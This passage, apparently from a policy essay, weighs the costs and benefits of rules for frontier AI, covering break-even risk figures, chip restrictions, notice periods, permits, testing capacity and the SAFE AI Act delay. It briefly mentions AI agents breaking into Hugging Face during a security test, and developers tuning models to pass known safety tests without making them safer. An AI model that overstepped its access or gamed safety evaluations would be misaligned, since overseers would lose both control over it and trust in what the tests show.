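American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). A catastrophe that killed one million Americans would therefore cost $10 trillion, not counting property damage. A rule with a social cost of $0.8 trillion would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of that catastrophe by more than 8 percentage points.

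The table shows how the answer changes with the cost of the rule and the size of the catastrophe. It counts only American deaths.

| Catastrophe | Harm | Rule costs $0.2 trillion | Rule costs $0.8 trillion | Rule costs $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack with no deaths | $1 trillion | 20 points | 80 points | never worthwhile |
| One million deaths | $10 trillion | 2 points | 8 points | 30 points |
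| A tenth of the population dies | $340 trillion | 0.06 points | 0.24 points | 0.9 points |
| Everyone dies | $3,400 trillion | 0.006 points | 0.024 points | 0.09 points |

A rule can't reduce a risk below zero, so someone who thinks the million-death catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of happening, and fears nothing worse, should reject the $0.8 trillion rule even if it would work perfectly. Removing the entire 5 percent would still fall short of the break-even figure. Someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that everyone will die should accept the rule if it removes a tenth of that risk, because 0.1 percentage points is about four times the break-even figure for that outcome.

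The break-even figure is also higher if the catastrophe is further away. If the million deaths were ten years away, discounting the harm at 4 percent a year would raise the figure from 8 points to 12, and the 10 percent rate that investors might apply to chips would raise it to 21. The calculation also has to include lives lost because of the rule. If the pause delayed treatments that would have saved 50,000 Americans, its social cost would rise by $0.5 trillion, which would raise the undiscounted break-even figure from 8 points to 13.

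The obvious objection is that these probabilities are guesses, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. The effect of a rule is even harder to estimate, because it is the difference between two guesses. When the break-even figure is as low as 0.024 points, a useless rule could appear to pass, since no evidence could distinguish a reduction of 0.03 points from none. A badly designed rule might also increase the danger, for example by moving development to a less careful country.

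But governments have to guess, because rejecting a rule amounts to assuming that it would reduce risk by less than the break-even figure. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without giving special weight to future generations. Jones compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was worthwhile even if future generations counted for nothing.

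Those arguments support paying for effective protection, but they don't show that any particular restriction works. The sum is most useful for ruling out expensive rules against moderate harms and for comparing rules that offer similar protection at different costs.

### Restricting new chips or charging for all of them

Climate economists have studied whether to restrict only new equipment or also put a price on using old equipment, a choice that applies to AI too. In *Instrument Choice and Stranded Assets in the Transition to Clean Capital*, Rozenberg, Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte compare a carbon price with policies aimed at new investment, such as efficiency standards. In their model, owners can't turn a polluting power plant into a clean one.

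A carbon price keeps the total cost to society as low as possible because owners stop using the most polluting plants early, but this strands those plants and their owners bear heavy losses at once. A standard that applies only to new plants lets the old ones run until they wear out. It costs society more in the long run, but it strands no plants and may be easier to pass. *Transition to clean capital, irreversible investment and stranded assets*, an earlier version of the study, separates the cost of using cleaner equipment from the extra cost of being stuck with old equipment.

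Suppose a government wants to cut frontier AI training by a fifth. It could charge a levy on all such training or restrict only training on chips bought after a certain date. Under the levy, developers would give up their least valuable training runs, at a cost of perhaps $30 billion. If only new chips had to comply, a developer with mostly new chips might give up good projects while another continued worse ones on old chips, and the same cut might cost $45 billion. But owners of existing chips would lose nothing under that rule, whereas the levy would make them pay for every run they continued.

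Chips go out of use much sooner than power plants do, so a standard for new chips would soon cover most of the industry. If capacity grew by 50 percent a year, chips bought before the rule would make up at most 44 percent of the total after two years. Two years could still be too long, because a single training run on old chips could produce a dangerous model, whereas carbon dioxide from old power plants does its damage as it accumulates.

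A government could instead focus on the most dangerous uses. Campiglio et al. (2026) use data on individual firms and find a "dirty tail" of very polluting assets that owners could retire early at low cost. AI may have a similar tail if a few very large runs create most of the danger, since developers could still use the chips for smaller runs. This comparison is a conjecture, because regulators have no measure of a model's danger equivalent to a power plant's emissions.

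### Changing the details of a rule

The table uses the earlier example of chips that a company bought for $10 billion, one year before a rule took effect. In the basic version, the rule permanently bans training, without notice, but lets companies run finished models. The resulting glut of computing cuts the chips' earnings by 40 percent.

| Version of the ban | Owner's loss |
|---|---|
| Basic version | $4.1 billion |
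| 18 months' notice | $2.4 billion |
| The ban ends after two years | $2.2 billion |
| The ban ends after six months, once developers pass safety tests | $0.6 billion |
| Existing chips are exempt | none |
| The ban also covers running finished models | $10.1 billion |

Advance notice saves more than the table shows, because companies can stop ordering chips they won't be able to use. But developers can keep training in the meantime. If capacity grew by 50 percent and training efficiency doubled each year, they would have about five times as much effective computation at the end of the 18 months. They might also rush to finish models before the deadline. Temporarily capping each training run at the size of the largest so far would reduce both problems while keeping most chips in use.

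An end date helps owners and lenders estimate the worst case. Proposed AI laws already include time limits, though for other purposes. The draft Great American AI Act would block certain state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A training ban with a fixed end date would let developers resume training even if the danger remained and Congress was too divided to act. Making the regulator decide whether to extend the ban would be safer, but investors would again have to guess how long it would last.

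Exempting inference saves $6 billion in the example, more than any other choice that leaves the training ban fully in force. The risk from this exemption depends on the models that already exist. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running during a security test, so a rule restricting only training might not have stopped them. Limiting the exemption to models that had passed safety tests would keep many chips in use without exempting every model.

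Grandfathering chips is riskier than grandfathering models, because developers can use exempt chips to train new models, whereas researchers can examine a model that already exists. If lawmakers do exempt chips, the exemption will lose its importance within a few years as the chips go out of date. Lawmakers can discourage a rush to build before the law takes effect by exempting only models and chips that existed when they introduced the bill. Emergency powers should still cover exempt models, because testers may discover a danger after release.

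Tradable permits would let a government limit total training while developers decided who could make the best use of it. Suppose one developer would gain $50 million from each extra unit of training, and another would lose $20 million for each unit it gave up. If the second sells the first permits for ten units, they gain $300 million between them, and total training stays the same.

This works well for carbon dioxide, but with AI, trading could increase the danger by letting one developer buy enough permits for an exceptionally large run, so the government would also need to limit the size of each run. If developers got free permits in proportion to their past training, they would have a reason to train more before the scheme began. Auctioning the permits would avoid this, but developers would have to pay for permission to use chips they already owned.

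A rule that releases computing capacity when developers pass safety tests keeps chips idle only while the danger remains, provided the tests are good and testers are available. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement would be only as effective as the capacity of CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, allows. It suggests that because there are about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

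Suppose those five developers each finish three models a year, and one team needs two months to test a model. Two teams could test 12 of the 15 models, so the waiting list would grow by three a year. A third team of 30 people, at $500,000 each, would cost $15 million a year. In the earlier example, a new model earned an extra $500 million a month, so one day's wait would cost its developer more than the third team costs in a year.

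Faster testing doesn't make the tests more reliable. Developers might adjust their models to pass known tests without making the models safer, and officials might feel pressure to approve a model while billions of dollars of equipment sits idle. Testers therefore need secure funding and the power to change the tests.

Requiring disclosure would reduce losses earlier, by discouraging investments that depend on governments never acting. Anthropic's filing already describes the risk of regulation, but specific figures would help investors more than a general warning. Every large developer could report how much it would still owe, and how long its cash would last, if a government stopped its training for a year. The requirement wouldn't delay protection. It would also have to cover private companies, since OpenAI has no listed shares. It wouldn't help much if lenders ignored the figures.

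Collateral affects who pays for the loss more than how large the loss is. It can also discourage waste. The security that Wisconsin demanded from Oracle, for example, gives the company a reason not to ask for more power equipment than it needs. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that in many cases, making companies liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them in advance. But liability has little effect on a company that couldn't pay, so lawmakers could also demand collateral against accidents.

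Suppose $0.5 billion of safety tests would lower the chance of a $30 billion accident from 5 to 2 percent. The tests are worth $0.9 billion to society. If the developer has only $10 billion to lose, the tests are worth only $0.3 billion to the developer, so it skips them. If its owners had to put another $10 billion into an account that victims could claim, the tests would be worth $0.6 billion to the developer and its owners, and the developer would run them. But smaller developers might not be able to raise the money, and a developer in trouble couldn't use the account to get through a pause. Even a large account would cover only a tiny part of the losses from a catastrophe that killed a million people.

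### The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay

If Congress passed the draft SAFE AI Act in mid-2027, most of its duties would take effect around the start of 2029, after the reported 18-month delay and as President Trump's term ends. Investors would know the date in advance but not how strictly the next administration would enforce the law.

The delay would give developers time to renegotiate compute commitments, reduce chip orders and prepare buildings for other tenants. Critics say it is too long given how fast AI advances. *Radical Optionality*, an essay about preparing governments for powerful AI, warns that capabilities now advance within months, so acting too late could leave no chance to govern them. A developer that replaced its main models every six months, roughly Anthropic's recent pace, could do so three times before the duties began.

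In the earlier example, 18 months' notice saved the chip owner $1.7 billion on a $10 billion purchase. If a rule affected $200 billion of similar chips, owners would save about $34 billion. If half of that came from customers who would otherwise have paid lower rents, the net saving to society would be $17 billion. By this rough calculation, the delay would be worthwhile only if it raised the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by less than 0.17 percentage points. A delay in paperwork may meet that condition, but a delay in stopping a model that testers already consider dangerous is much less likely to.

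Some duties need much less preparation than others. *United States*, Tam's overview of frontier AI laws, notes that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. The governor had signed that law about three months earlier. Annual independent audits in Illinois will not begin until 2028. Even audits may not need so long. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

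Congress could therefore start incident reporting and emergency powers immediately, and require audits within a few months. These measures would leave few chips idle unless a regulator found a reason to stop a model. The case for an 18-month delay is strongest for the limits on growth, because they are the most likely to disrupt existing contracts. A temporary limit on the largest training runs could reduce the danger during that delay.
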